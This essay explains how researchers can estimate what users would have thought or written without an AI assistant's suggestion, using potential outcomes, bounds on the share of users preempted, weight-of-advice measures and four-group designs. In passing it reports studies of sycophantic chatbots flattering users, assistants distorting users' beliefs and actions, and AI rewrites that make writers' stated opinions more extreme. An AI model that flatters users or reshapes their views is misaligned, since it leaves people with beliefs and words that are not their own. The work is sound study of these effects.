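# Measuring what users would have thought or said had the assistant not intervened

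## Defining what the user would have thought or said

A preempted thought is one that a person would have had without an AI assistant's response but does not have, or does not express, because of it. A response means anything the assistant shows, including an answer to a question, a suggested argument, the end of a half-typed sentence, or a summary. Researchers who study preempted thoughts have to estimate the user's own answer, the one the user would have reached without seeing the response, even though it never happened. Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they ask how a treated patient would have fared without the treatment, and many of the methods for studying assistants come from the statistics of cause and effect.

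Suppose an employee is writing to an employer to propose a four-day working week. Whenever the employee stops typing, an assistant built into the word processor offers an argument, such as that rested staff get as much done in four days as in five, or that a shorter week will help with recruitment. The proposal's obvious weak point is that somebody has to answer the phones on the fifth day. Will the employee raise this objection about staff cover unprompted, that is, before the assistant or anyone else has mentioned it?

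If the finished letter doesn't mention staff cover, an analyst can't tell why, even if the company behind the assistant has a complete log of every pause, suggestion and keystroke. The log would look the same whether the employee would never have thought of staff cover, was seconds away from thinking of it when the assistant suggested the argument about recruitment and the letter went in that direction, or did think of it and decided the letter was long enough.

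Collecting more logs does not fix this. An analyst could compare pauses where a suggestion appeared with pauses where none did. But suggestions appear when people stop typing for a while, and those people are presumably stuck, thinking hard or taking a break. Their letters would have differed from other people's even without suggestions. *CoBe* (Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues), a test of whether language models can rewrite a story after one event in it changes, uses the death of President Kennedy to illustrate the problem. Given that Kennedy was killed, if Oswald did not shoot him, somebody else did. This is an inference from associations between events. If Oswald had not shot him and there had been no other gunman, Kennedy would have lived. This is a claim about changing one event and leaving the rest of the scene alone. *CoBe* cites a mathematical result that data on associations cannot,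 in general, answer questions about what would have happened. An analyst who looks up letters written without suggestions learns what such letters usually contain, not what this employee would have written without this suggestion.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) ran into the same limit when it analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for distortion of users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. For the most part it rated only the potential for distortion, because a transcript seldom contains the user's real values. To find distortion that had actually happened, it relied on traces such as expressions of regret ("it wasn't me"). It found distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations, distorted beliefs in 0.048% and distorted value judgments in none. The paper describes these figures as probable lower bounds, since a user may never notice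 the distortion or never come back to complain. Preempted thoughts should leave even fewer traces, because users can't regret leaving out an objection that never came to mind. If someone such as an employer raises it later, the log won't include that conversation.

### Potential outcomes and the estimand

Statisticians represent the missing answer with a symbol. The unit of study is one user at one moment, here the employee at a particular pause. Let Y equal 1 if the employee goes on to raise staff cover in the letter and 0 if not. Y(1) is the value of Y if the response appears at that pause, and Y(0) is the value of Y if it does not. These are the two potential outcomes, and the effect of the response on this employee is Y(1) − Y(0).

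Only one of the two outcomes ever happens. If the argument about recruitment appears, we can observe Y(1) but not Y(0). Because we can't observe both values for the same unit, we can't observe the effect on it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Each outcome has two possible values, so every employee belongs to one of four types.

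| Type of employee | Without the response, Y(0) | With the response, Y(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the objection either way | 1 | 1 |
| Preempted | 1 | 0 |
| Prompted | 0 | 1 |
| Never raises it | 0 | 0 |

An employee writes a letter with the assistant's argument on the screen. If the letter leaves out staff cover, either the employee would have raised it without the response and was preempted, or they would never have raised it. If the letter includes it, either the employee would have raised it anyway, or they raised it only because of the response. The log therefore narrows four types of employee to two, but it isn't enough to tell which of the two the employee is.

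Sometimes a person can get round the problem by trying both conditions in turn. In Holland's example, someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on feels sure that it would otherwise have stayed off. This assumes that the result does not depend on when the trial takes place and that an earlier trial does not affect a later one. Both assumptions usually hold for lamps, but the second fails for writers. An employee who drafts the letter alone and thinks of staff cover will remember it when drafting again with the assistant, and in the opposite order the employee will remember the assistant's arguments.

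A study also needs an estimand, the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. The question "Does the assistant stop people thinking?" has to be replaced with something more specific, such as the following difference. Among employees who pause for at least three seconds while drafting such a letter, it is the proportion who mention staff cover before sending it if the argument appears at that pause, minus the proportion who do so if the argument does not appear. Each part of this definition affects the result. If the deadline were "within a minute" instead of "before sending", for instance, an employee whom the argument merely delayed, and who mentions staff cover two paragraphs later, would count as preempted. The share of employees who are of the preempted type is a different estimand, and it cannot be calculated from the difference between the two proportions.

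### Thinking, saying and endorsing

"What the user would have thought or said" covers both whether the employee would have thought of staff cover and whether they would have mentioned it in the letter. A third outcome is whether, on reflection, they would want it there.

What a user would have thought can easily differ from what they would have said. An employee who badly wants a four-day week might think of staff cover at once but deliberately leave it out of their letter, with or without an assistant, so a count of letters that mention it will understate how many people thought of it. The assistant could also lead the employee to think more but write less. For example, if it adds an argument about output in four days, the employee might start thinking about the fifth day but write nothing about it because the page already looks finished.

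Sharma and colleagues make a similar distinction in their definition of disempowerment, which covers inaccurate beliefs, value judgments that are not authentically the person's own, and actions that do not fit the person's values. They imagine someone who has to take a position on a development project that would clear a forest. This person knows what the forest is worth and cares about it but is short of time, and so asks an assistant to draft a public comment. The comment misstates the person's view but leaves the view itself unchanged. They also count it as distorted action when opinionated writing assistants shift the opinions expressed in people's texts. A letter about the four-day week that omits staff cover could be a similar case, and a researcher who has only the letter would wrongly conclude that the writer never thought of staff cover.

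Endorsement is the hardest of these to measure, because no behaviour in the session corresponds to it. A researcher can show the employee two versions of the letter afterwards and ask which one they stand behind, but by then the employee has read the objection in one of them. Whether a drop in the other outcomes is bad also depends on endorsement. If most employees would, on reflection, prefer to wait and raise staff cover at the meeting, the letters may be better when fewer of them mention it. The figures below count what employees write, since that is the easiest to observe.

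### Four meanings of "had the assistant not intervened"

Y(0) has so far meant the outcome without the response. Holland stresses that an effect is always relative to some other cause, even when that other cause is only the absence of the first, and an assistant's response can be absent in at least four ways.

The narrowest definition removes only this response and leaves everything else unchanged. An employee who has seen suggestions at earlier pauses probably expects another, and some will wait for it. What they write when none appears shows how assistant users behave when they briefly lack help, and it is still influenced by any ideas they took from the earlier suggestions.

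A wider definition removes the assistant from the whole session. The employee opens a blank page, no earlier argument has steered the letter towards recruitment, and nobody is waiting for anything. This comparison measures the effect of all the suggestions together, which may be much larger than the effect of the last one.

A still wider definition asks what the user would have thought or said if they had never had an assistant. This user might be better at finding flaws in a proposal, after years of practice doing it alone, or worse, having missed years of suggestions that would have taught the habit of looking for them. It is hard to say in advance which effect matters more. This definition is also hard to study, because researchers cannot give a habitual user a different past, and people who have never used an assistant differ from those who have in many other ways.

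Finally, the employee might have turned to another source of help, such as a friend or a search engine. A friend who loves the idea of a four-day week may talk the employee out of every doubt. A search engine may return an article that lists staff cover as the first objection, and the employee would then raise the point largely because of the article. Under this meaning, the own answer is the user's own only in that it does not come from the assistant.

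The next table gives invented figures for the example. In every row, 20% of employees raise the objection when they use the assistant in the ordinary way.

| Comparison | Raise it without the assistant | Raise it with the assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| This response withheld | 35% | 20% | −15 points |
| Session without the assistant | 45% | 20% | −25 points |
| User who never had an assistant | 30% | 20% | −10 points |
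| Conversation with an enthusiastic friend | 10% | 20% | +10 points |

The same assistant, behaving the same way, therefore suppresses the objection in the upper rows and encourages it in the bottom one. Tappin argues in the 2026 essay *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the choice of comparison can change the sign of a chatbot's effect as well as its size, so the effect is not a fixed property of the chatbot. Tappin acknowledges that researchers already know this, but says it keeps getting lost when experiments are reported in headlines.

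Tappin's leading case is a set of experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree. People who discussed a real quarrel with a sycophantic chatbot ended up more certain they were right than people who discussed one with a non-sycophantic chatbot. But in one experiment, the researchers had instructed the non-sycophantic chatbot to regard the user's actions as unreasonable and unacceptable. The headline figure, that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, mostly compares chatbots with anonymous strangers on the internet and advice columnists. Most people in a quarrel would presumably have talked to a spouse or a friend, who might well flatter them more than the chatbot did.

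Other studies in the essay show this more directly because they include several comparisons. In an experiment on loneliness, people who talked with the language model GPT-3 for 15 minutes felt less lonely afterwards, by about the same amount as people who talked with an anonymous stranger. People who watched YouTube or sat with their thoughts did not feel less lonely. In experiments on beliefs about crime rates and vaccine safety, people who used ChatGPT were more accurate afterwards than people who looked nothing up, but no more accurate than people who ran their own internet search. Most of this work used models that are now old, and none of it measured preempted thoughts. It supports the principle but provides little evidence of how large the differences would be for a letter about working hours.

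Tappin argues that no baseline is inherently more correct than another, because each serves a different goal, but that anyone who wants to know what chatbots do to individuals and society has to compare them with whatever people would otherwise have been doing. That seems right, and it leaves room for narrower comparisons. A designer deciding whether a suggestion should appear at a given pause needs to know what happens when it does not appear, not whether the employee would have called a friend. An employer considering switching the assistant off for all staff needs to know how the session would go without it. Tappin adds that broad comparisons are complicated by adoption, which changes the alternatives. Once everyone has a chatbot, the friend the employee would have called may be busy talking to one, so this year's baseline may not hold next year.

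The European Union's AI Act prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if people then decide something they "would not have otherwise" decided and significant harm follows or is likely to follow. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply, and require a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. An assistant that offers honest arguments for a four-day week would fall far short of meeting them. But the test depends on what the person would otherwise have decided, and Tappin could find no statement in the Act or the guidelines of whether "otherwise" means with no AI, with a different version of the same AI, or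 with the other sources the person might have used.

### What a randomized study gives, and what it leaves open

Once the comparison is chosen, for example with this response withheld, a researcher can estimate the average effect by randomizing. At each eligible pause, a random draw decides whether the argument appears. Because the draw does not depend on who is typing or what they are about to think, the employees who see the argument differ only by chance from those who do not. The proportion who raise staff cover among those who saw the argument estimates the average of Y(1) for everybody, and the proportion among those who did not see it estimates the average of Y(0). If the proportions are 20% and 35%, the estimated average effect is 20 − 35 = −15 percentage points. In Holland's account, this is the statistical solution to the fundamental problem because it replaces an effect on one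 person, which nobody can observe, with an average over a population, which a study can estimate.

This approach does not recover any individual's missing answer. The researcher knows that the argument lowered the rate by 15 points, but not whether any particular employee who saw it and left out staff cover would otherwise have raised it. Less obviously, the researcher does not know how many of these employees would have done so. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives an example in which half the users of a website click a button in version A and half click it in version B. The change may have affected no one, or it may have turned every clicker into a non-clicker and every non-clicker into a clicker, so that half the users lost something and half gained. The experiment's results would be the same either way, however many users took part. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures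 of benefit* (2023) describes the belief that a randomized trial reveals the share of people who benefit as a common misunderstanding.

The two percentages limit how many employees the response could have preempted. In a group of 100, for example, 35 would raise staff cover without the response and 20 would raise it with the response.

At least 15 employees are preempted, meaning that they are among the 35 who raise the objection without the argument on screen but don't raise it when the argument appears. The number is exactly 15 if all 20 who raise the objection with the argument on screen come from the original 35. If some of the 20 raise it only because the argument made them think of staff cover, then more than 15 of the original 35 must have dropped it.

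At most 35. Only someone who would have raised the objection can lose it, and there are 35 such people. All of them can lose it at once provided that the 20 who raise it with the argument are all new, and there is room for that, since 65 employees would not have raised it without the argument. (There is a second ceiling, which does not bite here: a preempted employee is silent when the argument appears, and 80 employees are.)

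The table shows both extremes and one case in between. All the columns would produce the same experimental result.

| Out of 100 employees | Response prompts nobody | The two outcomes are unrelated | Nobody raises it both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise it either way | 20 | 7 | 0 |
| Preempted | 15 | 28 | 35 |
| Prompted | 0 | 13 | 20 |
| Never raise it | 65 | 52 | 45 |

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general rule. If p₀ is the proportion who raise the objection without the response and p₁ is the proportion who raise it with the response, the share preempted is at least the larger of 0 and p₀ − p₁, and at most the smaller of p₀ and 1 − p₁. They also prove that these limits are sharp, meaning that no analysis of the same two numbers can narrow them. The range from 15% to 35% would therefore remain even with unlimited data, and sampling error adds further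 uncertainty.

To get a single figure, researchers usually assume monotonicity, which here means that the response never causes anyone to raise staff cover who would not have raised it anyway. There are then no prompted employees, and the share preempted equals the drop in the average, 15%. The assumption is not unreasonable for an argument about recruitment, but it looks doubtful for the argument that people get as much done in four days as in five, because that argument may make a reader wonder about cover on the fifth day. A study can show that the assumption is false if some group of employees raises the objection more often with the argument than without it, but no study of this design can confirm that it is true.

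Another approach assumes that the two potential outcomes are independent, so that whether an employee would raise the point alone doesn't help predict whether the same employee would raise it with the argument on screen. The share preempted is then 35% of 80%, or 28%, as in the middle column. This assumption is hard to believe as it stands, since someone who has organised a rota is more likely to think of staff cover in both conditions. Researchers who use it therefore apply it within groups of people who share the same recorded characteristics. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (Liang and Wu, 2025) objects to all such assumptions because they concern how the two outcomes pair up within a person, which no data can show. It considers conclusions that rest on them unreliable and recommends reporting the range.

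Kallus shows that recorded characteristics can narrow the range without any such assumption. Suppose that 25 of the 100 employees have organised a rota, and that 20 of these 25 raise staff cover without the argument and 20 raise it with the argument, though not necessarily the same 20. Of the other 75, 15 raise it without the argument and none with it, so the totals are still 35 and 20. All 15 of these are preempted, because nobody in their group raises staff cover once the argument appears. Among the 25, at most 5 can be preempted, because only 5 are silent when it appears. The range for the whole group therefore shrinks from 15–35% to 15–20%. Liang and Wu prove that dividing the users more finely can never widen the true range, though the estimates of its two ends get noisier when the groups are small. Kallus also proves that the range narrows to a single value only when, as with the 75,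 everyone with the same characteristics does the same thing in at least one of the conditions, which will rarely be true of people writing letters.

The argument about recruitment could displace staff cover through its content or through the time the employee spends reading it. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) derives separate bounds for the share of people whom a treatment harms directly and the share whom it harms through an intermediate step, and shows that the shares need not add up to the total. Its constructed example can be adapted to this case. In half the employees, the content of the argument drives out the objection, but the extra reading time brings it back. In the other half, who would not have raised the objection, the content suggests it and the extra reading time makes them lose it again. Nobody is preempted overall, yet each route on its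 own removes the objection for half the employees. A designer who saw a total of zero and then shortened the suggestions so that reading them took no time would leave the first half without an objection that they would otherwise have raised.

*Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* reports that some researchers consider it unreasonable to claim any knowledge of how two outcomes pair up in one person when only one of them can ever occur. They would object to estimating a "share preempted" at all, even as a range of 15% to 35%. The average effect of −15 points does not depend on how the outcomes pair up, which is a good reason to report it first.

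### Whether a preempted thought is a loss

Statisticians who work on these bounds usually call this share the fraction harmed. The label is natural for drugs, but applying it to thoughts assumes that these users were harmed, which is an open question.

*What happens when AI speaks a truth just before you do?*, a 2025 essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum by kaedehamasaki, argues unusually directly that an assistant can harm people by stating an idea they were about to reach themselves, even when the AI is correct. In the essay's account, a person who is close to an idea asks an AI for help and gets back something very like it. The person takes the idea for something already known, feels that it is no longer their own, and stops pursuing it. The essay calls for assistants that sometimes ask a question in return or deliberately hold back an answer, and for education that protects a right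 not to be told too soon.

The essay asserts that this is already happening but offers no data. When a reader asked for examples, the author gave two imagined ones: a student whose half-finished insight the AI completes, and a researcher who loses momentum when the AI echoes an intuition. These are not evidence, but the hypothesis is more specific than the general complaint that AI makes people lazy. It implies that the loss should be greatest among people who were nearly there, and that it comes from a feeling about ownership, whereas the argument about recruitment attributes the loss to distraction. The hypothesis also shows how scoring can mislead. If the assistant itself mentions staff cover, more letters will contain the objection, and a researcher who counts mentions will report a gain, but one who counts employees who raise it unprompted will find that all 35 who would have thought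 of it alone have lost the chance.

One could argue that nothing bad has happened to those 35. If the assistant mentions staff cover and adds a rota that solves the problem, the employee gets a better idea than they would have had, gets it sooner, and sends a stronger letter. Sharma and colleagues, who study disempowerment, would accept much of this. On their account, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation has lost a skill without losing power. They also don't treat deferring to others as a problem in itself. Their concern is whether the person ends up with false beliefs, value judgments that are not their own, or actions that do not fit their values.

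The reply is strong if two factual conditions hold. First, the replacement must be better than the thought it replaces. In the original example, the employee received an argument about recruitment, which did not replace the lost objection about the phones. Second, the lost activity must resemble navigating by the stars. But looking for the weak point in one's own proposal may be part of seeing one's situation accurately, and Sharma and colleagues count the loss of such skills as disempowering. The crowding-out rate, which is the number of thoughts lost for each one the assistant supplies, cannot show whether either condition holds because it counts trivial and decisive objections equally.

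Asking users whether they are satisfied does not help much. Among conversations that Claude's users rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users had visibly taken on false beliefs. Ratings were below average when users had acted against their own values, but the researchers had often identified those cases by the regret users expressed. An employee who never thought of staff cover has nothing to regret yet and will probably rate the assistant highly.

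## Recording the user's own answer before the assistant speaks

A researcher who wants to know what the employee would have written can ask before the assistant shows anything. The employee answers a question, the software locks the answer, the assistant shows its response, and the employee answers the question again. Psychologists who study advice call this the judge-advisor system. A "judge" estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an advisor's estimate and may revise their own.

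The first answer can be a rating, a list of reasons or a full draft. Rating from 0 to 100 how well a four-day week would work at the company takes a few seconds, but the rating doesn't show whether the employee has thought of staff cover. A list of reasons shows this if the employee is willing to write the objection down. A draft also shows which reasons the employee would choose to send, but it takes the longest, and once the letter is finished there is little left for the assistant to help with.

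The question needs careful wording because it can also suggest ideas. "Is staff cover a problem?" names the objection. "What might your employer object to?" is less direct, but it prompts the employee to look for objections, which they might never have done alone. "Which points do you plan to make?" is probably about as neutral as a question can be. The researcher also has to decide whether the assistant may read the locked answer. If it does, it will respond to what the employee wrote, perhaps differently from how it would have responded at the pause.

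Even a well-worded question captures only what the employee has thought of so far. Someone who would have remembered the phones two paragraphs later will leave them out of a list made at the first pause. Once an employee has written "staff cover" in a locked list, the assistant can no longer preempt that thought and can only lead the employee to drop it from the letter. The locked answer is therefore good evidence of what the employee thought alone, but the change between the two answers measures revision rather than preemption.

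### The weight of advice

When both answers are numbers, researchers usually summarise the change as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose the employee first rates the four-day week's chances of working at 40, the assistant makes a case for 80, and the employee's final rating is 60. The employee moved 20 of the 40 points towards the assistant, so the weight is 20/40 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the employee ignored the assistant, and a weight of 1 means they adopted its figure.

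A user's final answer provides little evidence of the assistant's influence unless their initial answer is also known. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) gives the example of a person whose final prediction is close to a model's. The person may have started far from the model's prediction and moved closer, or may have been close all along.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor seemed poor, 37% when they knew nothing in particular about the advisor, and 48% when the advisor seemed good. Moving about 50% of the way would often be sensible, since the average of two independent, well-meant estimates is usually more accurate than either. Psychologists call the tendency to move less than this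 egocentric discounting. The procedure also works for matters of opinion. In *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*, participants rated from 0 to 100 how trustworthy a face looked, saw a piece of advice on the same scale, and revised their rating.

The formula is unreliable when the advice is close to the initial answer. If the two are equal, the denominator is 0 and the weight is undefined, even if the advice made the person much surer of their view. If an employee starts at 78, sees 80 and ends at 84, the weight is 6/2 = 3, three times the weight for adopting the advice exactly. Averaging this with the first employee's 0.5 gives 1.75, which doesn't describe how either employee responded.

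*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports two remedies. The first drops cases where the gap between advice and initial answer is under five units, and limits the remaining weights to between 0 and 1. The second fits a single weight to all the cases at once, which counts each case in proportion to the square of its gap. For the two employees here, the fitted weight is (40 × 20 + 2 × 6) / (40² + 2²) = 0.51, so the employee with a gap of 2 barely affects the result.

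Cutting high weights down to 1 probably does little harm, since *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* reports that overshooting occurs in about 6% of cases in the literature. Raising negative weights to 0 is riskier, because a person who moves away from the assistant's position is resisting it, and answering first may itself cause resistance. The formula in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* uses absolute differences, so it can't distinguish this resistance from agreement. Someone who guesses 400 km, reads 500 and moves down to 350 gets the same weight of 0.5 as someone who moves up to 450.

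An average can also mislead. If half the employees ignore the assistant and half adopt its figure, the mean weight is 0.5 although nobody compromised. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) therefore separately analyzes how often people change their answer and, when they do, by how much.

The scale doesn't record whether an employee considered staff cover for the phones, and their rating could go from 40 to 60 either way. To measure changes in written reasons and drafts, the researcher has to compare the texts and judge which points were kept, dropped or added, and these judgments introduce scoring errors of their own.

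### Comparing a writer's text with an AI version

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) collected all three kinds of first answer. In their main study, 1,501 UK adults each responded to three political propositions from a pool of 100, such as that the country should make COVID-19 vaccination mandatory. For each, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three AI models (2025 versions of Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT) then received the rating, the bullet points or the paragraph, and wrote its own paragraph. Participants edited the AI's paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion, then chose whether they would rather use the edited paragraph or their original one to explain their view to someone.

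Participants edited the AI's paragraph in 23% of cases, and most of the edits were small. They preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63.0% of cases (2,835 of 4,503) and preferred their own in 15.7%.

A separate group of 10,017 readers, who did not know that AI was involved, rated the paragraphs on 29 dimensions. Röttger and colleagues compared each writer's own paragraph with the AI version, including any edits, and left out the cases in which the writer preferred their own text. On a 100-point scale, writers seemed more confident with AI (by 7.8 points), more extreme in their opinions (4.5), more informative (23.4) and less angry (3.7). Writers whose own paragraphs seemed unusually hesitant gained 18.3 points in confidence, while those who already sounded sure of themselves gained 2.6, so the AI versions made people sound more alike. Follow-up studies brought the totals to 2,939 writers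 and 11,091 readers.

This is good evidence about expression because the two paragraphs come from the same person on the same proposition, so differences between people who use AI and people who don't cannot explain the gap. The gap also depended on how much of the writer's own answer the model received. Across the 20 dimensions with a 100-point scale, the average shift was 10.5 points when the model received only a rating, 10.2 when it received bullet points, and 4.8 when it received the full paragraph and an instruction to rewrite it. An employee who gives the assistant three bullet points about a four-day week should therefore expect a letter that sounds less like them than if they had given it a draft.

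The study can't show whether the writers' beliefs changed, because they rated their agreement only once, before the AI's paragraph appeared. Suppose a writer rates their agreement at 70 and then approves a paragraph that readers place at 75. The writer may still be at 70 and regard the difference as a matter of style, or may have moved to 75 while reading. Röttger and colleagues did measure belief change in readers, in a follow-up where 7,996 people rated their agreement before and after reading. The AI-assisted paragraphs shifted their ratings 1.41 points more than the human-written ones did. A second rating from the writers, and a control group of writers who rated twice without seeing AI text in between, would have shown whether the writers' beliefs changed too.

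In 1,477 cases, writers said they preferred the AI's paragraph because it reflected their opinion better than their own had. That is about a third of all cases and 52.1% of those in which they preferred the AI's paragraph. Some of these writers may be right, since people often hold a view that they can't put into words and recognise it when somebody else does. But when Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with the writers' descriptions of themselves, the match was worse for the AI-assisted text. Some writers presumably mistook a clearer paragraph for a more faithful one, and others may have adopted the paragraph's view as they read it.

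Unawareness of the risk doesn't seem to explain this. Writers generally disliked the idea that AI might make them seem more extreme, but in a follow-up with 669 new writers, warnings about this had no reliable effect on how often they edited the text or preferred it. The stakes were low, though, and people may read more carefully when the text is going to their employer.

If the employee mentions staff cover clumsily in their draft, and the assistant's version reads better but leaves it out, the employee may well say the new version is closer to what they meant. The locked draft still shows that they had thought of staff cover.

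### How answering first changes people

Every writer in that study wrote a paragraph before seeing the AI's version, whereas people who ask an assistant for a draft usually haven't written one. Asking them to answer first is likely to cause a lot of reactivity, which is when measuring a behaviour changes it. People who have to answer think harder about the question, and they may then defend their recorded answer against whatever the assistant offers.

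Some designers deliberately interrupt people to make them think before they accept a suggestion, using features called cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these on 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make a decision first, which they could then update, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

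When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those with a forcing function. Forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so this study can't isolate the effect of answering first. On the full task, which also included choosing the best replacement, when the AI was wrong, forcing significantly improved decisions only among people who enjoy effortful thinking. If reactivity varies this much from person to person, a researcher can't just subtract a standard figure from the literature.

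The kind of question also matters. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a piece of writing before they saw its draft. Questions about the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort. Adding what-if questions did not help further and may have done harm. Yet participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, which suggests that users are poor judges of how much a question has affected them.

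Answering first can also make people use the assistant more. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 130 people two well-known puzzles that lead most solvers to a wrong answer. Participants scored 33% on average without AI, 49% when they could consult ChatGPT from the start, and 67% when they first tried alone. Those who answered first sent ChatGPT about twice as many prompts, perhaps because they noticed the puzzles were harder than they looked. ChatGPT's answers were always correct in this experiment, so consulting it more could only help.

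The nearest evidence for writing comes from *Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), in which 60 people were asked for arguments supporting a health claim, such as that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of some illnesses. Half could use the language model GPT-4 from the start, and the other half had to save three ideas of their own before the software unlocked it. Participants who began alone had final ideas that overlapped less with the AI's (0.648 against 0.899 on a score based on shared words). They also felt more strongly that they had authored the result (4.99 against 3.97 on a seven-point scale) and felt more in control of the work. They produced more ideas on average, 5.6 against 3.9, but with so few participants this could be chance (p = 0.063).

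The study's design partly explains the difference in overlap. Ideas that people write before they see the AI's suggestions can't be copies of them, and participants who began alone had to have at least three. The result is therefore stronger evidence that people's own ideas differ from the AI's than that answering first changed how they used the AI later. One participant who had the AI from the beginning said that its ideas were "similar to ideas I was already thinking of". If so, the study recorded those ideas as the AI's, and nobody can now check whether the participant would have finished them without it.

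*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two assistants for choosing investment funds. RecommendAI proposed trades at the press of a button. ExtendAI required users to write a plan first, then inserted comments into it. Each of the 21 participants used both. RecommendAI had suggested 45% of the trades they made with it, while 23% of the trades they made with ExtendAI were not in their written plans.

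RecommendAI's 45% and ExtendAI's 23% count different things, so they don't show that planning first halves an assistant's influence. Someone who would have bought a fund anyway still counts toward the 45% if RecommendAI happened to suggest that fund, and someone who changes their own mind halfway through still counts toward the 23%. ExtendAI also had instructions to avoid recommending particular funds, so its users had less to copy. Reicherts and colleagues call the figures proxy measures and ran no significance tests on them.

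In their interviews, participants who were still making up their minds tended to welcome ExtendAI's comments, while those who had worked out a detailed plan got little from them and sometimes kept to the plan anyway. One admitted to treating useful feedback as noise because "you just want to believe in your belief". Such commitment could raise or lower the count of objections, since an employee who has listed staff cover may insist on keeping it, while one who has left it off may be reluctant to add it even when the assistant brings it up.

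Older research also suggests that people use advice less well when they have already formed their own opinion. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, had people estimate the calories in foods using other people's guesses. Participants who suspended their own judgment were less egocentric and more accurate than those who could form an estimate first. The 37% that Bailey and colleagues found for neutral advisors comes entirely from studies in which people answered first, so it may understate how much advice influences people who have not yet committed to an answer.

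But answering first can also make people less resistant to advice. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) reports five studies in which people who saw advice before forming an opinion adjusted away from it. Fewer of their estimates ended up close to the advice than did estimates from people who had answered first. The Association for Psychological Science's summary of this work, *Some Advice on Advice*, adds that people who answered first were more accurate and less swayed by bad advice.

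Recording the user's answer first can change the assistant's response as well as the user's reaction to it. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, argue that people who think a decision through before seeking advice are more likely to reveal their own view when they ask, and so to influence the advisor. An employee who has just listed staff cover in their own answer may mention it in the next request, and the assistant will then write about rotas.

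Recording an answer first may add little time when the answer is short. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022), the task took no longer when radiologists recorded a provisional decision before seeing an AI's reading than when they saw the reading first, though they rated the AI as less useful. The added time is clearer with longer answers. Participants in the investment study spent about 17 minutes on the step with ExtendAI, including 8 writing the plan, and about 9 minutes on the step with RecommendAI.

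### Using four groups to measure reactivity

A researcher can measure reactivity by separately randomizing whether each employee has to answer first and whether the assistant shows its response. This produces four groups, an arrangement psychologists call the Solomon four-group design. The researcher then counts how many final letters in each group mention staff cover. The figures below are invented, and the top row repeats the earlier example.

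| | Response withheld | Response shown | Effect of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee does not answer first | 35% | 20% | −15 points |
| Employee answers first | 50% | 44% | −6 points |

The 15-point drop shrinks to 6 points among employees who answer first, so asking for a first answer removed 9 points of the effect. A researcher who asked everybody for a first answer would have reported a 6-point drop and badly underestimated the assistant's effect in ordinary use.

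In the left-hand column, where people saw no response, asking raised the share from 35% to 50%, presumably because the question made them think about their proposal for longer. The 9 points are what remains after subtracting this effect. They could reflect commitment, closer reading of the response or something else, and comparing the four groups isn't enough to tell which.

Researchers are most likely to leave out the employees who answer first and then see no response, since their task looks pointless. Suppose that 42% of employees in both groups mention staff cover in their locked answers. In the final letters, this rises to 50% among those who saw no response, because they carried on thinking, but only to 44% among those who saw one. The response therefore lowered the final share by 6 points. Without the group that saw no response, researchers would probably just compare first and final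 answers, and the response would seem to have raised the share by 2 points.

*Thinking Twice* shows how much can depend on this missing group. When participants didn't answer first, ChatGPT raised scores by 16 points, from 33% to 49%. Participants who answered first scored 38% alone and 67% after consulting ChatGPT, but nobody made two attempts without it. If a second unaided attempt would also have scored 38%, ChatGPT added about 28 points, and answering first made it much more effective. If a second unaided attempt would have scored 51%, ChatGPT added the same 16 points as before, and the rest came from trying twice. Hussein Keke and colleagues attribute the gain to more reflective use of the AI, which is plausible given the extra prompts, but their three groups can't rule out the effect of trying twice. Buçinca and colleagues also had no group that decided twice without AI, and neither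 did Qin and colleagues, who eventually gave everybody AI.

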